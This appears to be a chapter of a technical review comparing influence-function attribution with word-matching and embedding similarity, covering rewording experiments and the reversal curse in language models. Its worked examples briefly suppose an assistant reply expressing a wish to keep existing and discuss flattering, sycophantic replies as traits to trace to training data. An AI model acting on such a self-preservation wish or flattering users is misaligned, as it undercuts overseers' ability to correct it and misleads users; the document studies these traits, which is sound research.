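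The pairwise test matters because the rank correlations can mislead. Plain and curvature-corrected gradients also had a negligible rank correlation, yet each predicted the other's choices well. This can happen because the researchers fitted the predictor separately for each query, so it could learn that one order was the reverse of the other. The low accuracy with which gradients and text similarity predicted each other is therefore stronger evidence of disagreement than their low correlation. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and also found that the similarity of their embeddings was a poor guide to the similarity of their gradients.

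The embedding rankings were more similar to the word-matching rankings from BM25 than to the gradient rankings. A gradient ranking that differs from BM25's is therefore not necessarily closer to one based on meaning.

To find out what the methods were responding to, Schoenegger and Roth inspected 60 cases by hand. They compared the five documents closest to a given document according to plain gradients, the model's last hidden state, one embedding model and BM25. For every dataset and pair of methods, they chose one document where the two lists of neighbours overlapped most and one where they overlapped least. Even where overlap was greatest, gradients and BM25 shared only one of the five neighbours in four datasets and two in the fifth, while gradients and embeddings shared between two and four.

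The gradient neighbours often had the same format or behaviour as the original document. In one case, the original and all its neighbours were questions that their accompanying text didn't answer. In another, every neighbour's answer was a number or date. BM25 matched prompt templates, and also found coding examples with the same keywords but unrelated goals. Some cases don't show whether wording, format or behaviour explains the match. For one refusal, the gradient neighbours were refusals in almost identical words, so all three matched.

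These 60 cases were extremes that the researchers judged themselves, and all came from models built on Olmo 3. The wider comparison has limits too:

- The researchers fine-tuned only with LoRA, on the attention weights, and did not retrain any model to check which method's ranking was right.
- A sample of 1,000 random documents may contain few that matter to a given query, so the correlations mostly describe how the methods order irrelevant documents.
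- The lexical scores were not ordinary BM25 searches. The researchers described each document by a list of its BM25 scores against the others, and counted two documents as similar if their lists were similar.

### Agreement at the top of the ranking

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) focused on the top-ranked documents. They had six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters complete 100 prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually". For each completed prompt, they ranked 100,000 web documents once by BM25 and once by influence computed with EK-FAC. The table gives the average results for OLMo2-1B, along with the share of top-ranked documents that two unrelated rankings would have in common.

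| Documents | Share found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Influence's top 100 that are in BM25's top 100 | 11% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 that are in influence's top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 that are in BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| BM25's top 100 that are in influence's top 20,000 | about 80% | 20% |
| Influence's top 100 that are in BM25's top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

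The agreement is far above chance, but 89 of the 100 most influential documents are missing from BM25's top 100. This doesn't contradict Schoenegger and Roth, because the top 100 documents are only a thousandth of the ranking and barely affect a correlation calculated over all of it. The overlap also depends on the curvature correction. When Anders and colleagues used plain gradient products, the two top-100 lists shared only 1 percent of their documents. Grosse and colleagues likewise found more word matches with EK-FAC than with plain products.

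The fourth and fifth rows differ because documents that share many words with the query usually have fairly high influence, but many influential documents share few. To save compute, Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and influence to refine the list. However, a filter that kept the 1,000 best word matches would discard 72 percent of the most influential documents on average.

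The averages don't show how much the results varied by prompt. The two rankings agreed almost completely for some prompts and not at all for others. Both methods gave nearly the same top three documents for "Renewable energy sources include", but entirely different ones for "If you look closely, you will notice". One possible reason is that "renewable" is a rare word that identifies a subject, while the second prompt consists of common words. Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by topic, so they could not test this. If this explanation is right, BM25 and influence rankings should also differ for flattering replies, which mostly consist of common words.

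Their measure of influence differs from the one needed to explain a reply. They ranked documents by the absolute size of the score, so a document that makes the text less likely could rank first. They also measured influence on the prompt and the completion together, so a document could rank highly by matching the user's words. They used the same 100,000 documents for all six models, so some scores may be for documents that a model never saw in training.

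### Overlap inside a training example

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the most influential training examples had high lexical overlap, which they measured between the two sentences inside each example. *Concept Influence* (2026) mistakenly describes this as overlap with the test input.

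One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". "Because you're having fun", paired with itself, was among the training examples that most supported the model's verdict. It has no words in common with the test pair, so BM25 would not find it. In both pairs, however, the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The model had apparently learned a superficial rule that reused words suggest that one sentence follows from the other, rather than memorizing a phrase.

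Some test pairs were designed so that every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. The pattern was about five times as strong for these pairs as for ordinary ones. When Han and colleagues added "not" to the second sentence, the pattern became much weaker and training examples containing negation became more influential. They describe such a pattern as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model relied on the feature.

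Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, added a baseline of randomly chosen training examples, in which the average overlap between the two sentences was 0.40. The average was 0.44 in the ten examples that plain influence functions ranked as most influential, so a random sample would show most of that overlap too. With normalized gradients, it was 0.56. They computed influence only for the last layer, which may be why their result for plain influence functions is weaker than Han and colleagues'.

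They also compared influence with the similarity of the model's internal states. The two rankings had only a modest correlation, but both found examples that affected the model's predictions, so a disagreement between rankings doesn't mean that one of them is wrong. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, removing the 500 examples ranked highest by influence functions and retraining lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.53. Removing the top 500 by the best similarity measure lowered it by 0.54, and removing 500 random examples lowered it by 0.02.

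### Comparing matched documents

To support a claim of semantic influence, a researcher must show that related documents have more influence for some reason other than shared words. The simplest control is to print each document's BM25 rank beside its influence rank. If an influential document is thousands of places down the BM25 ranking, a match on rare words probably doesn't explain its influence. The comparison can also reveal documents that rank high by BM25 but much lower by influence. For a prompt about opening a locked door, an irrelevant text about Scrum, a method for managing software projects, ranked third by BM25 but 9,772nd by influence.

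A low BM25 rank does not rule out every lexical explanation. BM25 ignores word order and would give little weight to a shared phrase of common words, such as "I would rather not". Splitting text into words can also hide shared tokens, although Anders and colleagues got similar results when they split it in other ways.

A better control separates theme from wording by comparing four groups of documents. The figures below are invented. They show each group's average influence on a reply in which an assistant says it wants to continue existing.

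| Subject | Shares words with the reply | Shares few words with it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine facing shutdown | 0.050: "The robot begged to continue existing." | 0.012: "Leave me on, the computer pleaded." |
| Something else | 0.030: "The club will continue under its existing rules." | 0.002: "The bakery opens at six." |

In this example, shared words add 0.028 when the subject is unrelated, so a document could easily rank near the top through shared words alone. But a related subject also has a separate effect, adding 0.020 among documents that share words and 0.010 among those that don't. A list of only the top documents would have shown mostly texts like the one about the robot, which could rank highly because of either their words or their subject.

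Unrelated documents with matching words are a demanding test. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark of invented functions, TRAK, another gradient-based method, found about 90 percent of the genuine documents when each function had a single document and there were no such distractors. When they added one distractor for every genuine document, TRAK found almost none of the genuine ones. Its earlier success was therefore weak evidence that it could distinguish the right function from familiar wording.

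This comparison can mislead if the groups differ in other ways, so a researcher should match the documents for length, format and how well the model predicts them. Related documents that share few words may also be unusual. Most stories about a machine facing shutdown mention shutting down, and those that don't may treat the subject only indirectly, so the comparison could understate the effect of theme. Rewording documents avoids relying on these unusual ones, but editing introduces other problems.

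### Removing names and templates

Another control is to replace names that appear in both the query and the document, and to remove shared templates such as "You are a helpful assistant". If the document keeps its influence, those matches were not the reason for it. If it loses influence, the result is ambiguous, because names carry meaning. Renaming Hal "Susan" removes a matching word, but it also removes a reference to a famous fictional computer. The model may also assign the edited text a lower probability than the original, which could raise the document's influence. A fair comparison would need equally disruptive changes to names that the query does not contain.

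For templates, a researcher can also vary format and content separately, as Kim and colleagues did by putting the same questions into seven answer formats. Their baseline was 280 pairs of datasets that had neither the same questions nor the same kind of format. Gradient similarity among these pairs averaged −0.001 and reached at most 0.03, so the similarity of about 0.4 between datasets with the same kind of format was well above the noise.

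Changing the query can also cancel the effect of shared wording. Suppose a user shows an assistant a poem, and a researcher compares the replies "Your poem is wonderful" and "Your poem is clumsy". Subtracting a document's influence on the second reply from its influence on the first removes whatever the document contributes equally to both, including matches on "your poem is". The difference still includes exact matches on "wonderful", so this control works best with many differently worded pairs of replies.

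*Concept Influence* goes further by replacing the reply with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept. It then looks for documents that affect activity along that direction. This should make the results depend less on the wording of any one reply. But because the direction comes from a model trained on text, it could partly represent words typical of the concept, so the other controls would still be useful.

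### Maps of influence within a document

Researchers can also colour a document's text by each token's share of its influence. If nearly all the influence falls on one shared name, a thematic explanation looks weak. If it is spread over a passage with few shared words, the passage probably matters for some reason other than word overlap. Grosse and colleagues' lists were filtered to remove documents with highly concentrated influence. Researchers should colour the text before applying any filter of this kind.

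The maps don't show what would happen if someone deleted a token, because a token's share comes from the gradient at its position, which also depends on everything before it. The shares also depend on the loss. In a task that sorts objects into queues called "Birch" and "Cedar", Yu and colleagues mapped a document that stated the rule behind one of the model's answers. With the standard loss, the highest scores fell on irrelevant names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Switching to the negative log-odds moved the highest scores to the name of the correct queue and raised the document to 12th.

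The important tokens in the second map were words that also appeared in the answer. Someone who took every shared word as a sign of shallow matching would have dismissed the more accurate map. A shared word can supply the fact needed for the answer, as "Cedar" does in a document stating that a certain kind of suitcase goes to Cedar.

### Ratings, baselines and the choice of queries

Theme should be rated blind, because a reader who expects a connection can usually find one. Raters see the documents without their scores, mixed with random documents and BM25's top results. They should rate subject, behaviour and format separately, so that a refusal doesn't count as a match for a harmful answer. Shared words can still influence blind raters. Abdalla and colleagues found that people's judgments of relatedness partly follow word overlap, so a theme rating is partly a measure of wording.

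Different baselines rule out different explanations:

- **Random documents** show how many of the top documents would seem related by chance. They set a low standard, since almost any search for relevant text will do better.
- **Lists from other queries** reveal documents that rank highly for everything. To use them, a researcher shuffles the lists among the queries and asks raters to judge the mismatched pairs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the same high-loss examples tended to dominate plain influence rankings for different queries.
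- **An untrained network** shows how much of the ranking comes from the text and the network's design instead of from learning. In the same study, influence rankings from trained and untrained versions of BERT had a correlation of −0.30 for film reviews and 0.02 for pairs of sentences. A low correlation is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the trained model's ranking reflects meaning.

Choosing many queries before looking at the results guards against picking a striking example. Agreement between influence and BM25 ranged from none to almost complete across 100 prompts, so a researcher could support nearly any conclusion with a single prompt. A claim about sycophancy should rest on flattering replies to many kinds of request, because fifty replies that all begin "What a great question!" would mostly repeat the same test. The results should show the spread as well as the average.

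Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* that how results are summarized can also change the conclusion. They asked models questions and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they used BM25 to find training documents about its content and others that contained expressions of confidence, then compared the two sets' influence on the stated probability.

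For OLMo2-13B, the single most influential document usually came from the confidence set, but the average over ten documents favoured the content set. When Xia and colleagues compared every content document with every confidence document, the content document was more influential in only about 44 percent of pairs. Reporting only one of these measures would have hidden the conflict. Xia and colleagues also can't separate the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning, because they took gradients only at the input embeddings, where documents have influence only through shared tokens.

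### Partial correlation

When exact matches are scarce, a researcher can adjust for word overlap statistically. Suppose raters have scored a large sample of documents for how well their theme matches a query. Across the sample, influence correlates at 0.40 with theme and at 0.60 with BM25, and theme correlates at 0.50 with BM25. If theme were linked to influence only through shared words, we would expect their correlation to be about 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. The actual correlation is 0.40, so 0.10 is left over. The partial correlation rescales this remainder to allow for the variation that BM25 has already explained:

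$$r_{IT\cdot B}=\frac{r_{IT}-r_{IB}\,r_{TB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{IB}^2)(1-r_{TB}^2)}}=\frac{0.40-0.60\times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.25)}}\approx 0.14$$

Here I is influence, T is theme and B is the BM25 score. Before the adjustment, theme accounts for 16 percent of the variation in influence (0.40²). After it, theme accounts for about 2 percent of the variation that BM25 leaves unexplained (0.14²). The standard error is about 0.10 with 100 documents, so a value of 0.14 could easily be chance, and about 0.03 with 1,000 documents. Influence scores often include a few extreme values, so ranks are safer to use than raw scores.

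Measurement error can make the partial correlation too high or too low. BM25 is an imperfect measure of the wording that a model responds to. If a fifth of the variation in its scores is noise, its true correlations are 0.60/√0.8 = 0.67 with influence and 0.50/√0.8 = 0.56 with theme, and the partial correlation falls to 0.04. If BM25 is accurate but two-fifths of the variation in the theme ratings is noise, the partial correlation rises to 0.21. Having several people rate each document makes it possible to estimate the noise in the ratings. Kim and colleagues made a similar correction to their gradient similarities, based on how consistent the gradients were within each dataset.

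The sample should also come from the whole corpus. A document among the 100 most influential that shares few words with the query must rank highly for some other reason, perhaps its theme. Theme and wording can therefore be negatively correlated within the top 100 even if they are positively correlated across the corpus.

A more basic problem is that adjusting for BM25 can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, because a model has access to a document's theme only through its words. Stories in which a machine resists being switched off contain words such as "shut down" because of what they are about, and the model may recognize the theme from those words and learn from it. A partial correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model learned only phrases. A clearly positive partial correlation, after allowing for noise in BM25 and differences in format, is much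 better evidence that theme matters beyond the words that BM25 counts.

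## Experiments that reword training text

Adjusting for BM25 can't fully separate shared words from shared meaning. A more direct test is to rewrite a text so that its words change but its meaning stays the same, or the other way round.

### Rewording the query

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They picked three training passages: a Wikipedia text about the band OAG, a CNN article on Barack Obama's election, and an account of how Carl Bosch scaled up a chemical process. They had GPT-4 rewrite each passage to increasing degrees, then used the rewrites as queries and checked how highly the original passage ranked among about 320,000 training texts.

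Their attribution method, In-Run Data Shapley, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint result among its contributors by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. Retraining a language model on every possible subset of its data is out of the question, so Wang and colleagues divide a single training run into its steps. At each step, the change in the query's loss is approximately a sum with one term for each text in the current batch. A document's score adds up its terms:

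$$\phi(d)=\sum_{t\,:\,d\in B_t}\eta_t\;\nabla L_q(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L_d(\theta_t)$$

Here B_t is the batch at step t, θ_t is the model's parameters at that step, and η_t is the step size. The score is positive if training on the document lowered the query's loss. This score is the ideal form of TracIn, which in practice uses only a few saved versions of the model. A second-order version also accounts for how the texts in a batch interact, so near-identical copies share the credit.

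The table gives the average rank of the original passage for each kind of query, where 1 is the highest.

| Method | Query contains the passage word for word | Paraphrase | Significant paraphrase | Similar topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | 1 | 1 | 32.3 | 145.6 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | 1 | 1 | 32 | 141.6 |
| Influence function | 1 | 1 | 39.3 | 292 |
| BM25 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 20,917.3 |

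BM25 beat the gradient methods on the significant paraphrases, which were less thorough than the name suggests. The paraphrase about OAG still listed every band member and three song titles, so it kept the rare words that BM25 relies on. The gradient methods' lower ranks aren't necessarily mistakes, since other training texts may have helped more with the query. With only three passages, a single one could also account for most of the difference. For example, ranks of 1, 1 and 95 would average 32.3.

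The evidence for semantic influence comes from the similar-topic queries. For the text about OAG, the query was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. On average, the gradient methods placed the original passage in the top 0.1 percent of the training texts, while BM25 placed it only in the top 7 percent. Shared rare words therefore can't explain the high gradient ranks, though shared phrasing might explain some of them. For example, the query based on the Obama article was about the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, but it kept the original's opening, "The morning after", followed by what The New York Times "declared". The comparison also included no unrelated queries, so a passage that scores well for almost any text would look relevant here.

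Another limitation is that In-Run Data Shapley measures a passage's effect when the model trains on it, and that effect may fade later. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pretraining runs that differed only in one 194-token passage, inserted at step 200 of 9,536. The passage's effect had decayed by the final step. The influence function avoids this problem because it uses the finished model, but Wang and colleagues computed it only for the last linear layers.

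### Altered copies of a string

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) changed the training data rather than the query. They generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each sequence into a collection of books, one exact and nine with some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books.

They then tested whether the model's loss on the exact sequences revealed that it had been trained on them. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted sequence has a lower loss than a randomly chosen sequence that was not in the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

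| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy | 0.59 |

Altered copies therefore strengthen the model's memory of the original, even when a third of their tokens differ. The researchers call this mosaic memory because the model seems to assemble the sequence from overlapping fragments.

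That could be because the altered copies share tokens with the original or because they share its meaning. The latest version of the study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), compares the two explanations. It measures the value of an altered copy as a fraction of an exact one. In one run with the model GPT-Neo 1.3B, an exact copy plus nine copies with 10 tokens replaced were as detectable as 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered copies were therefore equivalent to 5.36 exact ones, or about 0.60 each.

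The researchers first replaced tokens either at random or with words that another language model considered likely in that position. With 10 tokens replaced, a copy was worth 0.54 if the new words were random and 0.65 if they were likely. With 15 likely replacements, it was worth 0.52, slightly less than with 10 random ones, so choosing likely words helped less than leaving five more tokens unchanged. A likely word can still change the meaning of a sentence. For example, "the band hired a drummer" could become "the band hired a singer".

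A second experiment used paraphrases by three language models, which should preserve the meaning better. The table's last column is an estimate, interpolated from the study's results, of what a copy would be worth if it shared as many tokens with the original as the paraphrase does and had likely words in place of the rest.

| Paraphrases by | Tokens shared with the original, out of 100 | Value of a paraphrase | Value of a word-swapped copy with the same overlap |
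|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Paraphrases had no more value than word-swapped copies with the same overlap, so there is no sign here that preserving the meaning helped. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a paraphrase usually also changes the word order, which matters a great deal in this test. Shuffling chunks of a sequence so that just 10 percent of token pairs changed places lowered the copy's value to about 0.53. Shared meaning may have made up for some of the value that paraphrases lost through reordering.

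Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on tokens. In support, they found almost the same decline in value for near-gibberish sequences, which had little meaning to preserve. They caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently, since their experiments continued the training of existing models, all with fewer than 3 billion parameters. When they compared model sizes, altered copies had about the same relative value for models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and slightly more for one with 125 million.

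The outcome measure also favours shared tokens over shared meaning, because the AUC depends on the probability the model gives to the exact original wording. A model could learn all the information in a set of paraphrases and still do poorly on this test.

### Near-duplicates in real training data

Altered copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and estimated that, on average, about 4,000 more sequences were within 14 edits of each one and more than 20,000 were within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow the same template with different names and figures.

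A search for exact matches can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model has been trained on a phrase. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* makes a related point about tests that count a text as training data only if it shares an exact run of tokens with the corpus. If "What a wonderful poem!" is in the data 1,000 times, variants such as "What a wonderful story!" may appear far more often, and training on them would reinforce most of the same string.

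### Using a fact in new ways

A model may be able to recite a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half.

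| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard sentence order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly and could answer questions about the people in the fine-tuning data, but they couldn't answer the same questions about anyone else. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. Questions were answered with much success only for the birth date, at 33 percent, and the birth date always came right after the name in the biographies.

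To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could hardly predict the employer until the word just before it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the earlier text, including the birth date and the university, instead of from the name alone. A question that contains only the name lacks those other cues. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. The name was the only reliable cue in every version, so the model had linked the facts to it.

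Models can also learn to answer questions about people in their training data without seeing varied wording. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, models with one biography per person correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half. Rewording the biographies of only some people also improved answers about those with a single biography. Variety in one part of the data can therefore change how a model stores what it learns from another part.

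More recent work finds a similar benefit in models that have already had ordinary pretraining. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the models on either one statement of the fact, repeated in two formats, or 24 varied examples.

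The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. Models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often state a fact without being able to apply it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, but this wasn't the main reason for the improvement, since a set of 24 examples that only asked for the fact or restated it reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

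Part of the benefit may come from never repeating the same input. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the training text slightly each time, so that the model can't tie a fact to one exact string of words. This helped three families of models learn facts, but training on both corrupted text and paraphrases worked best, so paraphrases must do more than prevent exact repetition. Researchers who plant facts in training data now often build in variety from the start. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), for example, used a language model to write 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language.

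### Different outcomes, different effects of wording

Replacing exact copies of a string with paraphrases removed at least two-thirds of the copies' effect on memorization, but varying the wording of the biographies made their facts usable. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Exact copies all reinforce the same sequence of tokens, while varied copies reinforce whatever they have in common, such as the link between a name and an employer.

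An influence ranking can reflect either of these, depending on the query. If the query is a sentence from the training data, near-copies of it have a built-in advantage, as they did for famous quotations. There is less reason to expect them to rank first when the query is a new question about the same fact.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that a sentence's log-probability can be a poor guide to whether the model can use the fact in it. They taught a model 20 facts in a row, using repeated statements, and then examined the facts for which it got every question wrong. The statements of these facts had kept a median of 69 percent of the log-probability they gained when the model learned them. An influence function queried with such a statement could therefore identify the documents behind a fact that the model can no longer use. Most of the failed answers contained content from a fact the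 model had learned later. The researchers didn't control for how much each round of training changed the model, so part of the forgetting may come from larger changes rather than from the repeated wording.

The influence of a passage about a similar topic is the hardest of these outcomes to judge. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that influence depends less on rare words than BM25 scores do, but they reported ranks rather than amounts of influence. A passage could rank 146th out of 320,000 and still have a negligible effect on the query.

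None of these experiments measured a trait such as sycophancy. A stock compliment like "Great question!" is a string, so exact and nearly exact copies should influence it most. A general tendency to flatter has to appear in response to prompts the model has never seen, which makes it more like using a fact than repeating a string. If this comparison holds, 1,000 different flattering replies should teach sycophancy better than one reply repeated 1,000 times, even though each might have little influence on any particular compliment. Experiments that rewrite the responses in fine-tuning data can test this directly.

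## Word order and the reversal curse

Turning a sentence around changes only the order of its words, while a paraphrase usually changes the words too. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" has the same eleven words as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", so BM25 gives both sentences the same score for any query. They also state the same fact. Grosse and colleagues found that the two sentences differ in influence. If influence depended only on shared words, or only on shared meaning, it should be about the same for both.

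### Invented facts in both orders

The researchers noticed the effect in the documents that most influenced the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington". In the top documents, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before the name. This order held even for the larger models, whose top documents varied a good deal in phrasing.

To test this, they wrote sentences of their own and computed how much each would influence a query if it were in the training data. One query had the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Another had the prompt "Gleem is composed of" and the completion "hydrogenium and oxium". Both facts are invented, so the model could not already know them, though real facts gave similar results. The sentences fell into six groups:

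| Sentence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning, completion still after the rest | Stays high |
| Completion removed | Close to zero |
| Meaning changed | Lower |
| Unrelated sentence | Close to zero |
| Order reversed, so the completion comes first | Much lower |
| Order reversed and the related phrase deleted | About the same as with the order reversed |

The reversed sentences kept some influence, but it came only from the string "Zorald Pfaff". Deleting the phrase about Astrobia's presidency did not change this influence. Another copy of the name makes the model slightly more likely to produce it, whatever the sentence says about him, so the remaining influence is not evidence that the model would learn a weak version of the fact.

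### English and Mandarin

Order also matters for translation, which is a skill rather than a single fact. The query was a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential documents also had English before Mandarin.

Grosse and colleagues took one of these documents, a passage about a pop star's career that alternates English and Mandarin sentences, and swapped the order within each pair. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the passage's influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020, so the English added 0.096 when it came first and 0.010 when it came second. The researchers say that swapping the languages generally cut influence at least tenfold. In this example, the total fell about fourfold, but the English contribution fell nearly tenfold.

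A pop star's career is unrelated to frisbee, so neither theme nor shared English words can explain the high score. The passage and the query share a procedure, which is to go from English to Mandarin, in that order.

### Why order matters to a gradient

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's layers. The lower layers begin processing the text the model has already read, and the upper layers work out the details of its next prediction. In the Astrobia query, the lower layers handle the description and the upper layers handle the name, but in a reversed training sentence these roles are swapped. Each layer has its own weights, so a change in how the lower layers represent Zorald Pfaff does not directly change how the upper layers predict his name.

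The structure of the gradient leads to the same conclusion. Two texts have a high score when they contain positions where both the prediction error and the preceding text match. In the query, the preceding text describes Astrobia's first president and the next token begins "Zorald". A sentence in the same order has a matching position. In the reversed sentence, the name comes first, so the text before it contains nothing about Astrobia. By the time Astrobia appears, the model is predicting other words.

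This also explains why deleting the related phrase had so little effect. The model reads from left to right, so its loss on "Zorald Pfaff" depends only on what comes before the name. Deleting later words leaves that part of the score unchanged and removes only what those words contributed themselves, which was evidently almost nothing.

The researchers warn that a model might still learn to generalize across word orders through nonlinear processes that influence scores do not capture. Finding out whether models fail to learn facts in reverse requires training them.

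### Training on facts in one order

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on facts about invented celebrities. They wrote 30 facts with the name first, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the original order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked the model questions it had not seen.

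| Order in training | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is lower than the 96.7 percent partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

The researchers also tested whether the models had learned something too weak to show up in their answers. They gave models a description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the dataset. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuning runs across four model sizes. They then fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of a Llama model, including the attention weights that Grosse and colleagues' scores leave out, and its accuracy on reversed questions was near zero too. Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same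 failure in models trained from scratch. These training experiments confirm the pattern in the influence scores, at least for facts that appear in the training data in only one order.

Berglund and colleagues call this failure the reversal curse. GPT-3 models of every size reversed the same statements with 97 to 100 percent accuracy when they were given in the prompt, so the failure isn't an inability to reason.

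They also tested GPT-4 on real people. When they asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a given parent 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 had supplied all 1,573 parents itself, so its forward score on those pairs was 100 percent, and the gap is wider than the two figures suggest.

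The cause is less certain here than in the fine-tuning experiment, because the researchers did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid giving information about individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Order bias or missing meaning

A model might fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it hasn't learned how fathers and sons are related. Or it might understand the relation but be unable to retrieve a fact against the order in which it learned it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. Some families appeared with their relations stated both ways, so the models could learn what the words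 mean. For the test families, the text included only one statement of each relation, such as "A is the father of B". The researchers could then ask two kinds of question:

- "Who is the son of A?" The model has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it still goes from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" The question uses the same relation word as the training sentence, but the model has to go from B to A.

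In the best settings, accuracy was above 95 percent on the first kind and far lower on the second. Symmetric relations such as friendship showed a similar gap, although reversing "A is a friend of B" requires no inverse word. The gap almost vanished for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from order bias, not from a failure to grasp inverse relations.

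This is also good evidence against word matching. The harder question repeats the word "father" from the training sentence, while the easier one replaces it with "son". The models could handle a change of wording that required knowing what the words mean, as long as the names stayed in the same order. However, the training text came from a few templates, and the researchers did not test whether the same gap appears in pretrained models.

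### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to include both orders in the training data. Other remedies change what the model has to predict. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested training that hides some words and makes the model restore them, so that it sometimes has to restore the first name in a fact from the second. On invented celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 45 percent for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, and reached 86 percent for BERT, which reads text in both directions. But when the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy was 0 percent for both.

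The models' internal states also gave little sign that a fact and its reverse share a single representation. The states for the two remained far apart. In Gemma, a simple linear classifier could not tell whether a step from one fact's state led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately, although a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

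In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a remedy that needs no reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about Alice's marriage. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered 50 percent of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

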